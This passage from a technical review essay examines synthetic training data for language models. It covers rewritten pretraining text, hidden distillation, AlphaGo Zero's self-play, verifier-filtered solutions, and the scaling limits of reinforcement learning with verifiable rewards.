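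Some of the student's improvement seems to be knowledge transferred from SmolLM2. Rewrites lowered the loss on program code from 1.106 to 0.694, which accounts for about a third of the improvement in the average loss. FineWeb-Edu contains little code, but SmolLM2 had been trained on large code collections. Rewrites slightly raised the loss on the two sources from C4, a collection of ordinary web pages.

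### Rewriters trained on the same text

A second experiment removed most of the outside knowledge. Roberts and colleagues set aside 5 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu and trained a rewriter on them for one pass. The rewriter then produced many versions of the same documents. A student model of the same size trained on the originals and the rewrites, and its compute budget included generating the rewrites. They repeated this with models of 550 million, 837 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters.

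A model that has only been pretrained cannot reliably follow a request to rewrite text, so each rewriter needed help from other models. Roberts and colleagues fine-tuned each one on examples in which a stronger model, GLM-5.2, had rewritten 1,000 of the documents. These examples came to 7 million tokens, or 0.14% as many as the original 5 billion. GLM-5.2 and another model also judged which fine-tuned version wrote best.

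The resulting rewrites were often poor. One rewriter turned a page about a geometry toy into an arithmetic problem and gave 62 × 5 as 252. In comparisons by the two judges, the chosen rewriters beat SmolLM2 only 28% to 39% of the time.

Even so, at every model size, the best mixture had a lower loss than the best run on human text alone. The best share of rewrites rose with the compute budget. For the largest model, it was 13% with enough compute for three passes over the human text and 71% with enough for 24 passes.

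The fitted constants for the model with 3 billion parameters help to explain the gain. The table gives the terms of the law in bits per byte:

| Training | Remaining loss E(R) | Data term | Repetition penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human text, 3 passes | 1.078 | 0.116 | 0.035 | 1.23 |
| Human text, 24 passes | 1.078 | 0.030 | 0.400 | 1.51 |
| 71% rewrites, same compute as 24 passes | 1.127 | 0.039 | 0.005 | 1.17 |

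The measured losses for the last two rows were 1.512 and about 1.165, so the law describes these runs well. At this share, the rewrites raise the remaining loss because they differ from the test text. They still help because they let the model train on about 82 billion tokens with fewer than five passes over each original. Training for that long on the originals alone would cause severe overfitting.

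This suggests that much of the benefit comes from varying the wording, and other methods of reducing overfitting might provide some of it. Roberts and colleagues scaled their training settings from a small reference model without retuning them for repeated text, and did not compare rewriting with ensembles or self-distillation. Retuning or using either of those methods could have narrowed the gap.

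The gain varied by task. The 3-billion-parameter model did better with rewrites on mathematics and code at every budget, but on question answering it did better with human text alone up to a budget of six passes.

### Are the gains hidden distillation?

If rewrites helped only by passing on what the rewriter learned from other text, a larger rewriter should usually help more, because it has learned more.

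Several experiments found that larger rewriters stop helping beyond a modest size. Kang and colleagues compared Llama 3 rewriters with 3 billion, 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The 8B model was better than the 3B model, but the 70B model was no better than the 8B model, and was worse for encyclopaedia-style rewrites. Roberts and colleagues cite two similar results by Maini and others. In 2024, a rewriter with 1.8 billion parameters gave most of the benefit of one with 7 billion. In 2025, with around a trillion tokens of training data, the benefit of a larger rewriter levelled off near 3 billion parameters.

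These comparisons do not rule out distillation. Even a small rewriter may have trained on trillions of tokens, and so may have learned far more than a student trained on a few billion. A better test is to train the rewriter on only the same human text as the student.

Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining, published by Yang and others in 2025, trains a generator on the pretraining corpus itself to produce new documents from related ones. According to Roberts and colleagues, a 3-billion-parameter model still gained from the generated documents. Their own experiment with 5 billion tokens suggests the same, though it used a small amount of outside input.

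That input may matter more than one would expect from its size. In a separate test, Roberts and colleagues gave the 1-billion-parameter rewriter the same two-stage instruction tuning that SmolLM2 had received. The student's loss fell by another 0.046 on average, but two sources, one of them program code, accounted for 80% of the reduction, and the loss rose on half of the sources. Instruction tuning can apparently pass on content as well as a writing style.

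Kim and colleagues give two more reasons to think that distillation is not the whole explanation. When they increased the student from 300 million to 1.5 billion parameters, the gain from Llama's rewrites grew by at least 0.06 nats, even though the larger student was closer to Llama in ability. They also cite a 2025 experiment by Kotha and others, in which Llama 3.1 8B learned from 1.3 million tokens of articles. Repeating the articles raised its accuracy on questions about them by at most 3.5%, while training on its own rewrites raised it by 16.6%. No stronger model was involved, although Llama's earlier training probably helped it produce useful rewrites.

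Distillation therefore seems to explain much of the gain in subjects that the human text barely covers, such as code in FineWeb-Edu, but it does not explain all of the gain on text the student already has.

### Do rewrites stop helping large models?

In July 2026, Qin and colleagues projected that paraphrases would become ineffective for models with 7 billion parameters or more. Three months later, Roberts and colleagues reported a large gain for a model three times that size.

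The projection comes from a formula for the most that unlimited paraphrases can be worth, as a multiple of the original text:

maximum value = K × (D/N)^(−1.52) × N^(−1.30)

D is the amount of original text and K is a constant. With 20 tokens per parameter, the maximum falls from 0.7 for 600 million parameters, as given earlier, to 0.03 for 7 billion. The largest model that Qin and colleagues trained had 600 million parameters.

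This comparison gives the larger model more text as well as more parameters. If the amount of text stays fixed, the two exponents of N nearly cancel, and the maximum value rises only slightly with model size, as N^0.22. The projection therefore depends mainly on the extra text. Qin and colleagues also give inconsistent conditions for their warning. In their introduction, it applies to models above 7 billion parameters or datasets above about 80 tokens per parameter, but in a later passage it applies only when both conditions are met. The 22-billion-parameter model had only 3.5 tokens per parameter, so it meets only the first condition.

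The formula also has the doubtful implication that doubling the original text, while keeping the model the same size, lowers the total value of all possible paraphrases by about 30%. That may be true of the small models in the experiments, but it is a reason to be cautious about applying the formula to larger ones.

However, one result from the 22-billion-parameter run conflicts with the formula. Qin and colleagues assume that a paraphrased token is never worth more than a new human one, so under their formula, replacing human text with rewrites cannot lower the loss. In that run, replacing 24 billion human tokens with rewrites lowered the loss from 1.061 to 0.983.

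The choice of test text probably explains this. Qin and colleagues measured loss on unseen documents from the same collection as the training text, while Paloma includes many kinds of text that FineWeb-Edu lacks. Rewrites by a model trained on code can be more useful for predicting code than additional educational web pages. Rewrites did not help the larger model predict ordinary web pages from C4, a kind of text that FineWeb-Edu does contain. The run therefore refutes a general claim that rewrites stop helping above 7 billion parameters, but it does not show that they help large models predict the kind of text already in their training data.

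### Does rewriting remove the finite-data limit?

Rewriting lowers the finite-data limit but does not remove it. Kim and colleagues improved data efficiency 1.80-fold, which cuts the loss above the irreducible level by about an eighth. Separate rewrites stopped helping at around 32 per document. The gains from megadocs had not clearly levelled off, so the lowest loss they can reach is unknown. The data processing inequality implies that rewriting cannot supply a fact missing from both the documents and the rewriter's training.

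Part of the measured reduction also depends on text from outside the fixed dataset. Llama had learned from far more than 200 million tokens, so the 1.80 figure shows what a developer can gain by using an existing strong model. A developer who is training the strongest model so far, on all the available human text, has no such model to use. The experiment with 5 billion tokens is closer to that situation, and it did produce a gain, though a smaller one than the gains from rewriters with outside knowledge in subjects such as code.

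Nobody has run the same test near the scale of the largest models, which train on thousands of times as much text. Rewriters trained on that much text would make fewer mistakes, which should help. But the gain came largely from avoiding many repeats of a small dataset, and a developer with trillions of tokens may not need to repeat them so many times.

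## What changes when generated data is checked or comes from play?

A verifier can remove many of a generator's mistakes, a step that rewriting lacks, so a model can train on data that is better than the generator's usual output. In board games, a program can also search ahead for better moves than it would otherwise choose.

### How AlphaGo Zero learned Go

In 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo, which had learned partly from records of human games, beat Lee Sedol, winner of 18 international Go titles. Silver and colleagues then built AlphaGo Zero, which was given the rules of Go but no human games, and started by playing at random.

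AlphaGo Zero uses one neural network with two outputs. For any board position, the network gives a probability p for each possible move and a value v, which estimates who will win. Training repeats three steps:

1. **Search.** Before each move, the program runs 1,600 simulations, which take about 0.4 seconds. Each simulation follows a line of play until it reaches a new position, and the network estimates that position's value. Later simulations favour moves that have led to good positions, but also try promising moves that earlier ones neglected. The share of simulations that start with each move becomes its search probability, π.
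2. **Play.** The program chooses moves for both sides according to π. At the end, the rules give the result z, which is 1 for the winner and −1 for the loser.
3. **Retraining.** The network learns to predict π and z for positions from recent games. If the new version wins more than 55% of 400 test games against the best one so far, it takes over the production of games.

The loss for one position is:

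loss = (z − v)² − Σ π ln p + a small penalty on large parameters

The middle term is the same cross-entropy that language models minimise, but the target is the result of the program's own search instead of a word a person wrote.

AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in three days. After 36 hours, it had overtaken the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it beat that version 100 games to 0 in a match.

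The human-trained network from the earlier comparison had the same design but learned from games on KGS, an online Go server. It correctly predicted 60.4% of the moves in unseen KGS games, a record at the time. It played better at first, but the self-taught program beat it within 24 hours of training. Self-play therefore exceeded the limit of imitation, even though it produced a worse predictor of human moves.

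A larger network then trained for 40 days on 29 million games. It won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, which used the same learning algorithm but had started from human games. A program can therefore reach this level without human games, but they may not be why Master lost, since it also used hand-designed features.

### Why search gives better targets

In the earlier chess example, club players chose move A 60% of the time, B 30% and C 10%, although B was best. Suppose a network starts with the same probabilities and then runs 1,600 simulations. They reveal that A loses a piece three moves later, so most of the later simulations try B:

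| Move | Network's probability | Simulations | Search probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 200 | 12.5% |
| B | 30% | 1,300 | 81.25% |
| C | 10% | 100 | 6.25% |

Training on the last column raises the probability the network gives to B. The next search then starts with better probabilities, so it can use more of its simulations to explore what follows good moves.

If the network instead trained on moves sampled from its own probabilities p, the target would equal p on average. The network would then learn only sampling errors, which is how model collapse begins.

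Search still depends on the network's estimates of who is winning, which could be wrong, but the results of finished games correct them. Positions near the end of a game are usually the easiest to judge, and search can use accurate values there to choose better moves earlier.

The fully trained program had an Elo rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 when it played the network's most probable move without search. On this scale, a player rated 200 points higher should score about 75%. The lower rating was close to the 3,144 of the first AlphaGo, which used search and had beaten the European champion. Repeated training had therefore taught the network much of what the searches had found.

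### How playing strength grows with compute

The same method works for other games. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) trained AlphaZero separately on chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess). In chess, it overtook Stockfish after four hours of training. The finished version won 28 of 100 games against Stockfish and drew the other 72. DeepMind used most of the hardware to produce data, with 5,000 of its specialised processors generating games and 64 newer ones training the networks.

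In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 AlphaZero models to measure how training compute affects playing strength. The models played Hex, a game in which players try to connect opposite sides of a board, on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9. Between random and perfect play, ten times as much training compute added about 500 rating points. A player with twice its opponent's compute won about two-thirds of the time. Each increase in board size, such as from 7 × 7 to 8 × 8, multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by seven.

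Compute used for training could also replace compute used during play. With ten times as much training, a model needed about a fifteenth as much search to play equally well.

Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, found power laws in two other games, Connect Four and Pentago. When compute was plentiful, strength grew with the number of parameters, N:

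expected score of player 1 = 1/[1 + (N₂/N₁)^0.88]

A network with twice as many parameters as its opponent should therefore score about 65%. When compute was limited and each network had the best size for its budget, the exponent for compute was 0.55, so a player with twice the compute should score about 59%. The best network size grew with compute C roughly as C^0.62, so with ten times the compute, the best network was about four times as large.

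These curves have no term for a fixed dataset, because the program generates more games whenever it needs them. The curves flatten only when play is close to perfect. But the exponents come from small networks and simple games, and may not apply to chess or Go.

Larger networks do not always help, even with unlimited games to train on. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (Neumann and Gros, 2024) found that beyond a certain size, networks became worse at checkers and at Oware, a board game played with seeds. A ceiling at perfect play does not explain the decline, because other training settings produced stronger Oware players.

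The paper attributes the decline to which positions appear most often in the training data. Connect Four has a huge number of different endings, so any one late position is rare. Oware and checkers games often converge on a relatively small set of endings, which become some of the most common positions in the data. The larger networks predicted the outcomes of these positions better but became worse at early positions, where decisions matter more, so a program that produces unlimited data can still produce too many positions that matter less.

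### Learning chess from an engine's labels

AlphaGo Zero differs from a network trained on human games in both data and method, so its success alone does not show which one matters. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues kept ordinary supervised learning but replaced the human labels.

Researchers took about 530 million positions from 10 million human games on Lichess. For every legal move in each position, the chess engine Stockfish 16 spent 50 milliseconds estimating the player's chance of winning after that move. The resulting 15.3 billion estimates would have taken a single processor about 24 years. The researchers then trained transformers to predict these estimates. During a game, a trained model scores every legal move and plays the one with the highest score, without searching ahead.

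The largest model had 270 million parameters and reached a blitz rating of 2895 against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level. Nearly every game soon reaches positions absent from the training data, so the model could not have played this well by memorising positions. If the labels are good enough, supervised learning can therefore train a model to play far better than most people in the original games.

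Richer labels also helped. In a smaller test, a 9-million-parameter model that learned only Stockfish's best move solved 66% of chess puzzles, while one that learned the value of every move solved 83%. Most of the difference seemed to come from the second model having about 30 times as many labels.

In a tournament between programs, the largest model was rated 2299, below the 2711 of the Stockfish version that had labelled its data. Ruoss and colleagues note that this kind of training is unlikely to produce a model much better than the one that supplies its labels. AlphaGo Zero avoids this fixed ceiling because the search it learns from improves along with the network.

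### Checked answers in mathematics

Language models can also generate data for a verifier to check. In 2021, OpenAI released GSM8K, a set of 8,500 school mathematics problems with solutions written by people. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned GPT-3 models on 7,500 of them. They estimated that the largest model, with 175 billion parameters, would probably need at least 100 times as much training data, or about 750,000 problems with human solutions, to solve 80% of the test problems. They estimated that a model trained on the existing data would need 10¹⁶ parameters, about 57,000 times as many, to reach the same score.

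In one experiment, a model generated 100 solutions to each training problem, and a program marked each one right or wrong by its final answer. This produced about 750,000 marked solutions without any more human writing. A second model learned from them to estimate whether a solution was correct. On new problems, the first model generated 100 solutions and the second selected the one it rated most likely to be correct. This helped about as much as making the model 30 times larger.

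Two years later, *TinyGSM* (2023) trained much smaller models on new problems in the style of GSM8K, which GPT-3.5 wrote with solutions in Python. This raised the score of a 1.3-billion-parameter model from 44.6% to 68.2%, and a verifier trained using only the original human problems then took small models above 80%. However, GPT-3.5 was stronger than these models, so much of the gain was distillation.

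Today's leading models solve almost all of GSM8K, so researchers use harder tests such as AIME, an American competition for strong school students. *AgentMath* (2025) trained models on generated solutions that combine written reasoning with programs that do the calculations. After reinforcement learning, its model scored 76.2% on the 2024 AIME problems, compared with 68.7% for a model that used text alone. Quality control was essential, as an early version trained on 20,000 uncorrected examples scored only 35.3%, mainly because of inconsistent formatting and programs that would not run.

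### Training on a model's own solutions

In rejection sampling, a model attempts each problem many times, and developers train it on the attempts that reach the right answer. *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning* (Setlur, Garg and colleagues, 2024) compared this method with collecting more solutions from stronger models.

GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro first wrote new problems and solutions, which the researchers used to train models with 7 billion parameters. More of this data reduced errors only slowly. On GSM8K, the error rate fell roughly as 1/D^0.15, where D is the number of examples, so halving the error rate would take about 100 times as much data. On MATH, a harder set, the exponent was only 0.05, so halving it would take about a million times as much.

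Next, a trained 7-billion-parameter model attempted each problem 100 times, and the researchers kept up to four different correct solutions per problem. Training on these was as effective as doubling the number of problems and solutions from the stronger models. Training on just one solution per problem generated by the smaller model also worked better than training on one from a stronger model. Setlur and colleagues found that the original pretrained model gave the smaller model's solutions a higher probability than the stronger models' solutions. They argue that such solutions are easier to learn without memorising details.

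Adding more solutions to the same problems eventually stopped helping, and on GSM8K it made the model worse. The program checked only the final answer, so it accepted solutions that contained wrong or irrelevant steps. To test whether such steps were the cause, the researchers added bad steps to solutions that still ended with the right answer. Training on these solutions made the model worse than it had been before rejection sampling.

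Wrong solutions helped solve this problem. The researchers had the model write several new endings from each point in a failed solution and counted how many were correct. Suppose 6 of 10 endings are correct when they start just before a certain step, but only 1 of 10 when they start just after it. The step has reduced the chance of success by 50 percentage points, so it is probably a mistake. The researchers then trained the model to prefer a good solution to one that includes the damaging step.

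This improved results as much as training on eight times as much data from the stronger models' solutions alone. Training on pairs of complete right and wrong solutions gave no improvement, because it also discouraged the good steps in failed solutions. The new endings work somewhat like AlphaGo Zero's simulations, since both use extra computation to turn a single final result into information about earlier choices.

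### How accurate must a verifier be?

Suppose a model gets 20% of its attempts right, and a verifier accepts 95% of the right ones and 5% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 attempts:

- 200 are right, and the verifier accepts 190 of them.
- 800 are wrong, and the verifier accepts 40 of them.

The accepted data is 190/230, or about 83%, correct. The result depends heavily on how often the model succeeds:

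| Attempts that are right | Accepted data that is right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 95% |
| 20% | 83% |
| 5% | 50% |
| 1% | 16% |

A verifier that works well on easy problems can therefore let through mostly wrong answers on hard ones.

Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, worked out when filtered data is good enough to train on. They studied a classifier that chooses between two labels. If p is the share of generated labels that are wrong, φ the share of right labels that the verifier accepts, and ψ the share of wrong labels that it accepts, the accepted labels are mostly right when:

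(1 − p) × φ > p × ψ, or p < 1/(1 + ψ/φ)

With unlimited data, the classifier becomes perfectly accurate below this threshold and gets every answer wrong above it. The threshold is 95% in the example, where φ is 0.95 and ψ is 0.05, compared with 50% without a verifier.

This result is much more optimistic than the earlier regression result, in which any fixed share of bad data left a permanent error. The classifier only has to put each case on the correct side of a boundary, so it can learn to do this if most of the labels are right. But a regression has to find an exact value, and even a few wrong labels shift its estimate. Written solutions are probably somewhere in between, as the harm from a few bad steps suggests.

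Feng and colleagues tested their idea on calculating the eigenvalues of a matrix. A transformer trained on 200,000 examples was accurate to within 1% on about 20% of new matrices. When it produced 50 candidate answers for each matrix, at least one was accurate for 60% of the matrices, but the model's probabilities often failed to identify it, and the most probable candidate was accurate for only 19%.

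New models trained on 10 million of the transformer's unchecked answers did worse than the transformer. When a perfect verifier filtered the answers, accuracy nearly doubled. The new models beat the transformer even when the verifier accepted every right answer and about half of the wrong ones.

A stronger model is not always a better verifier. In another experiment, Llama 2 wrote summaries of news articles, and researchers compared ways of selecting some for further training. Llama 3 wrote better summaries than Llama 2, but its selections were about as useful as random ones. Llama 2's own selections worked better, perhaps because they were easy to learn.

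The best selections came from comparing each generated summary with one written by a person. Training on the top 12.5% beat training on all the human summaries. This method is useful for research, but it requires a human summary of every article, so it does not reduce the need for human data.

### Where repeated filtering leads

A verifier's mistakes can build up when a model generates, filters and retrains many times. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studied this with linear regression. The verifier has an estimate of the correct formula and accepts examples that are close to it. Each round moves the model towards that estimate, and the model eventually settles there if later rounds have enough data.

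For example, suppose the correct formula is y = 2x, the model starts with a slope of 1.6, and the verifier's accepted range is centred on a slope of 2.2. If each round halves the distance between the model and the verifier:

| Round | Model's slope | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.60 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 1.90 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 2.05 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 2.13 | 0.13 |
| Many | 2.20 | 0.20 |

The model improves for two rounds and then gets worse, though it still ends up better than it started. A stricter verifier speeds up this process but doesn't change the final result. Developers therefore need to test the model against real data and stop when it no longer improves.

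In experiments with handwritten digits, Yi and colleagues saw early gains followed by a plateau. They trained an image generator on 500 real images, then retrained it 40 times on the most realistic 10% of its own output. Its score on a standard measure of image error fell to 21.2, close to the 17.6 of a generator trained on 60,000 real images. Without filtering, the images became much worse.

The verifier in this experiment had learned from all 60,000 real images, so it passed on information that the generator lacked. Verifiers trained on fewer images gave smaller gains, and the weakest ones eventually made the generator worse. A learned verifier can thus make good use of existing human data, but it does not replace that data.

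### Proof checkers and new problems

A proof checker is a much stricter verifier than a check of the final answer, which can be correct even when the argument is bad, as in the mathematics experiments. It tests every step against the rules of logic, so it accepts no invalid proofs unless the software has a fault. If only one attempt in a thousand succeeds, the accepted proofs are still valid, but each one takes more computation to produce.

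DeepMind's AlphaProof applied AlphaZero's approach to proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. A language model translated a large collection of mathematics problems from ordinary language into millions of Lean statements. AlphaProof then searched for a proof or disproof of each statement and trained on the ones Lean accepted. A mistranslated problem could still be useful, because Lean can check a proof of any precise statement.

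At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, including the hardest, which only five contestants solved. It took up to three days on a problem, far longer than the contestants had. For each of the most difficult problems, it generated variants and trained on its proofs of them before returning to the original.

These variants address a shortage of suitable problems, which self-play does not have. In Go, the program plays against itself, so it faces new and harder challenges as it improves. In mathematics, a person or a program has to supply problems that are neither trivial nor too hard to solve. Setlur and colleagues had stronger models write problems similar to human ones and assumed that their answers were right. With a proof checker, a system can attempt problems it made up without knowing the answers in advance, but checking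 a proof does not show whether the theorem is interesting.

### When can compute supply the data?

A developer can turn compute into useful training data when a program can produce new tasks, a verifier can judge the attempts cheaply and accurately, and the model sometimes succeeds. The cost of the data then depends mainly on the success rate:

attempts per accepted right answer = 1/(share of attempts that are right × share of right answers accepted)

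In the earlier filter example, the model needs 1/(0.20 × 0.95), or about five, attempts for each right answer the filter keeps. If it succeeds only once in a thousand attempts, it needs about 1,050. If it never succeeds, pass-or-fail checking yields no right answers to train on, and the developer needs easier tasks, a better search or some human examples. As the model improves, the same budget produces more right answers and makes harder tasks practical.

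The tasks must also resemble the work the developer wants the model to do. A program can generate unlimited random matrices, but training on their eigenvalues will not teach a model much about history. Data from play also needs a suitable mix of situations, as the results for Oware and checkers show.

Go and formal proofs meet these conditions unusually well, because a computer can carry out the whole test. Much other work can only be tested by waiting for a result in the real world. Neumann and Gros point out that a robot has to interact with its surroundings to collect data, which is costly. A faster computer can propose more movements for the robot to try, but each physical trial still takes just as long.

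## Does training on checked, self-generated data reach a limit of its own?

A model that trains on its own checked attempts can always generate more of them, so it does not run out of data the way pretraining runs out of text. But the training could still stop improving the model. Most of the evidence on this comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks each attempt, for example by comparing its final answer with the known one.

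A widely used version compares each attempt's score with the average for the same problem. Suppose a model attempts a problem 16 times and gets 4 right. Right attempts score 1 and wrong ones score 0, so the average is 0.25. Subtracting the average leaves 0.75 for each right attempt and −0.25 for each wrong one. Training then makes the right attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 attempts get the same score, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

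### An S-shaped curve with a ceiling

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours measuring how scores rise during this training. Most of their models trained on a set of about 53,000 mathematics problems, and the score was the share of attempts that succeeded on 1,000 problems held out from the same set. An S-shaped curve fitted the results:

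score = R₀ + (A − R₀)/[1 + (C_mid/C)^B]

C is the compute spent, R₀ is the starting score and A is the asymptote. C_mid is the compute that gives half of the total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. Suppose R₀ is 25%, A is 65%, C_mid is 4,000 GPU-hours and B is 1.7:

| GPU-hours | Score |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 28% |
| 4,000 | 45% |
| 16,000 | 62% |
| 64,000 | 65% |

Quadrupling the compute adds about 17 points the first two times and only 3 the third time.

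The longest run trained a model with 8 billion parameters for 100,000 GPU-hours. A curve fitted to the first half of the run had an asymptote of 64.5%, and the second half followed the curve closely. Asymptotes from repeated smaller runs differed by up to about 2 percentage points.

Several changes raised the asymptote. A much larger model had a higher asymptote and overtook the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. Longer answers and larger batches slowed early progress but led to higher final scores. More precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the asymptote from 52% to 61%, so part of the first recipe's apparent ceiling came from numerical error. Other choices, such as how to average the loss over attempts, mainly changed how fast the model approached its asymptote.

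This division depends on the rest of the recipe. When Khatri and colleagues combined their best choices and then reversed them one at a time, the asymptote hardly changed, even when they removed the more precise arithmetic. Most reversals only made training less efficient.

### How much depends on the formula?

A power law for the same scores would be:

score = A − D/C^B

Here D is a fitted constant. This curve also has an asymptote, and the S-shaped curve takes nearly the same form at high compute. But when Khatri and colleagues fitted a power law to their longest run, using data from 1,500 to 50,000 GPU-hours, the estimated asymptote was 100%. Starting the fit at 5,000 GPU-hours lowered the estimate to 74%. The S-shaped curve gave 64.5% both times, which matched the level where the run flattened out.

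Other researchers have fitted curves with no ceiling below a perfect score. In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025) trained models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters and found that the error rate fell as a power of compute, a curve that approaches zero error. However, their 72-billion-parameter model solved only about 59% of the test problems, so a perfect score is a long extrapolation. The exponent grew with model size, but more slowly beyond 32 billion parameters.

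*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an S-shaped curve or a straight line, each fitted against the logarithm of compute, better predicted the results of later training. Both fitted the early results almost perfectly. With nearly twice as much compute, a model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while one also trained on coding problems levelled off as the S-shaped curve predicted. Forecasts for coding and planning tests were less reliable than those for mathematics.

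Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) also reports success rates growing linearly with the logarithm of training steps, with smooth gains on tasks the model had not seen in training. This linear trend can describe only part of a run, because a success rate cannot exceed 100%.

Ratings have no such maximum. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) trained game-playing programs and rated them by comparing their scores in the same game situations. Ten times as much compute added about 224 rating points in one game and 241 in another, and the trend held for runs with up to 100 times more compute. In one of the games, though, the best model size did not rise steadily with compute. Zheng and colleagues argue that not every possible environment has scaling laws.

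The curves show that particular runs level off, but not that all runs share the same limit. An estimate of where a run will level off is most believable when the run is long enough to show the curve flattening.

### New ability, or more reliable old ability?

Researchers also disagree about whether RLVR teaches a model to solve new problems. Their main measure is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is right. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is:

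1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a test has two problems, and training makes the model much better at A but unable to solve B:

| | Success rate on A | Success rate on B | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 2% | 16% | Nearly 100% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

The trained model is more useful to someone who wants one answer, but it can solve fewer problems.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports this pattern in mathematics, coding and questions about images. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, an original model with 32 billion parameters scored about 9 points higher than its trained version on pass@128. In another experiment, pass@1 on the training problems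 rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell.

Yue and colleagues read the original model's solutions to 25 school mathematics problems that it rarely solved. For 24 of the problems, at least one solution had valid reasoning, so lucky guesses did not explain the result. The researchers concluded that RLVR makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce. By contrast, distillation from a stronger model increased the number of problems the student model could solve.

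One reply is that these training runs were too short or too narrow. ProRL, a 2025 project, trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for 16,000 GPU-hours on a mixture of reasoning tasks. According to Khatri and colleagues, the trained model found solution strategies beyond the original model's abilities.

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked problems that the original model had failed in all 256 attempts. The model became able to solve some of them during training, but it lost the ability to solve others as training continued. Chance could explain some of the gains. A model that solves a problem 0.1% of the time has a 77% chance of failing all 256 attempts, and a 23% chance of succeeding at least once in another 256 without any training. A second experiment gives stronger evidence of real gains. Training on only the hardest group of problems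 raised overall pass@256 on difficult benchmarks above the original model's.

The latest results are mixed. Cheng, Huang and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model on mathematics, and its pass@1,024 fell on most mathematics tests. On BoxNet, a puzzle task that the original model rarely solved, pass@1 rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and pass@1,024 from 34% to 51%. About 13% of the trained model's solutions used a strategy absent from 16 attempts by the original model at the same question. That sample is too small to show that the strategies were new, since a strategy used 3% of the time has a 61% chance of being absent from 16 attempts. Cheng, Huang and colleagues also proved that changing how often a model uses its existing strategies can raise or lower pass@k.

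Chess lets researchers measure the effect of training more closely, because they can calculate the probability a model gives to every move. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* reports that on easy puzzles, training mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard puzzles, it sometimes raised correct moves from below 5% probability into the model's top three, but it also strengthened wrong moves, so pass@16 (the share of puzzles solved at least once in 16 attempts) stayed almost flat for the larger models.

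*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) gives a possible reason for the losses. If right answers are rare, a model may learn to repeat a common wrong answer before it samples a right one. But narrowing may not be inevitable, since Meta reports that both pass@1 and pass@16 rose on its training problems.

The sceptical view still has support. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found that training changed the probabilities of a model's final outputs but not how the model internally represented arithmetic errors.

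The disagreement is partly about what counts as a new ability. A language model gives almost any answer at least a tiny probability, just as AlphaGo Zero could have played a brilliant game by luck when its moves were still random. If training raises the chance of a correct proof from one in a billion to one in two, the model has gained a new ability for practical purposes. Most published experiments show smaller changes. They suggest that RLVR usually makes existing abilities more reliable and sometimes makes it practical to use the model on problems it rarely solved before.

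### When every attempt fails

The pass@k formula also shows why very hard problems are difficult to learn from. Training needs at least one success, and the chance of getting one falls quickly as the success rate falls:

| Success rate per attempt | Chance of any success in 16 attempts | Chance of any success in 512 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81% | Nearly 100% |
| 1% | 15% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 40% |
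| 0.001% | 0.02% | 0.5% |

Long tasks can easily have success rates this low. If a model has an independent 50% chance of getting each step right, it completes a ten-step task about once in 1,000 attempts and a twenty-step task about once in a million.

More attempts per problem help up to a point. *IsoCompute Playbook* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2026) used about 120,000 GPU-hours to study how to divide compute between attempts per problem and training updates. On hard problems, extra attempts helped the model discover rare solutions. The best number of attempts rose with the compute budget and then levelled off. Even on easier problems, 512 attempts remained the best choice when the researchers tried up to 2,048. They argue that this limit is expected when the model and the problem set stay fixed.

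Developers can also make the first success more likely. In *CoScale-RL* (2026), researchers collected more worked solutions to problems the model could not solve, trained the model on them, and used reinforcement learning once it began to succeed. This avoids waiting for the model to succeed by chance, but someone or something has to supply the solutions.

### Limited feedback and limited problems

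Even a successful attempt provides little feedback. In Khatri and colleagues' standard setup, each update used 768 attempts of up to about 14,000 tokens each. The model could write about 11 million tokens and receive at most 768 bits from the pass-or-fail verdicts. Pretraining on 11 million tokens would provide a label for almost every token. Sparse feedback increases the compute that training needs, but does not by itself limit how much the model can improve.

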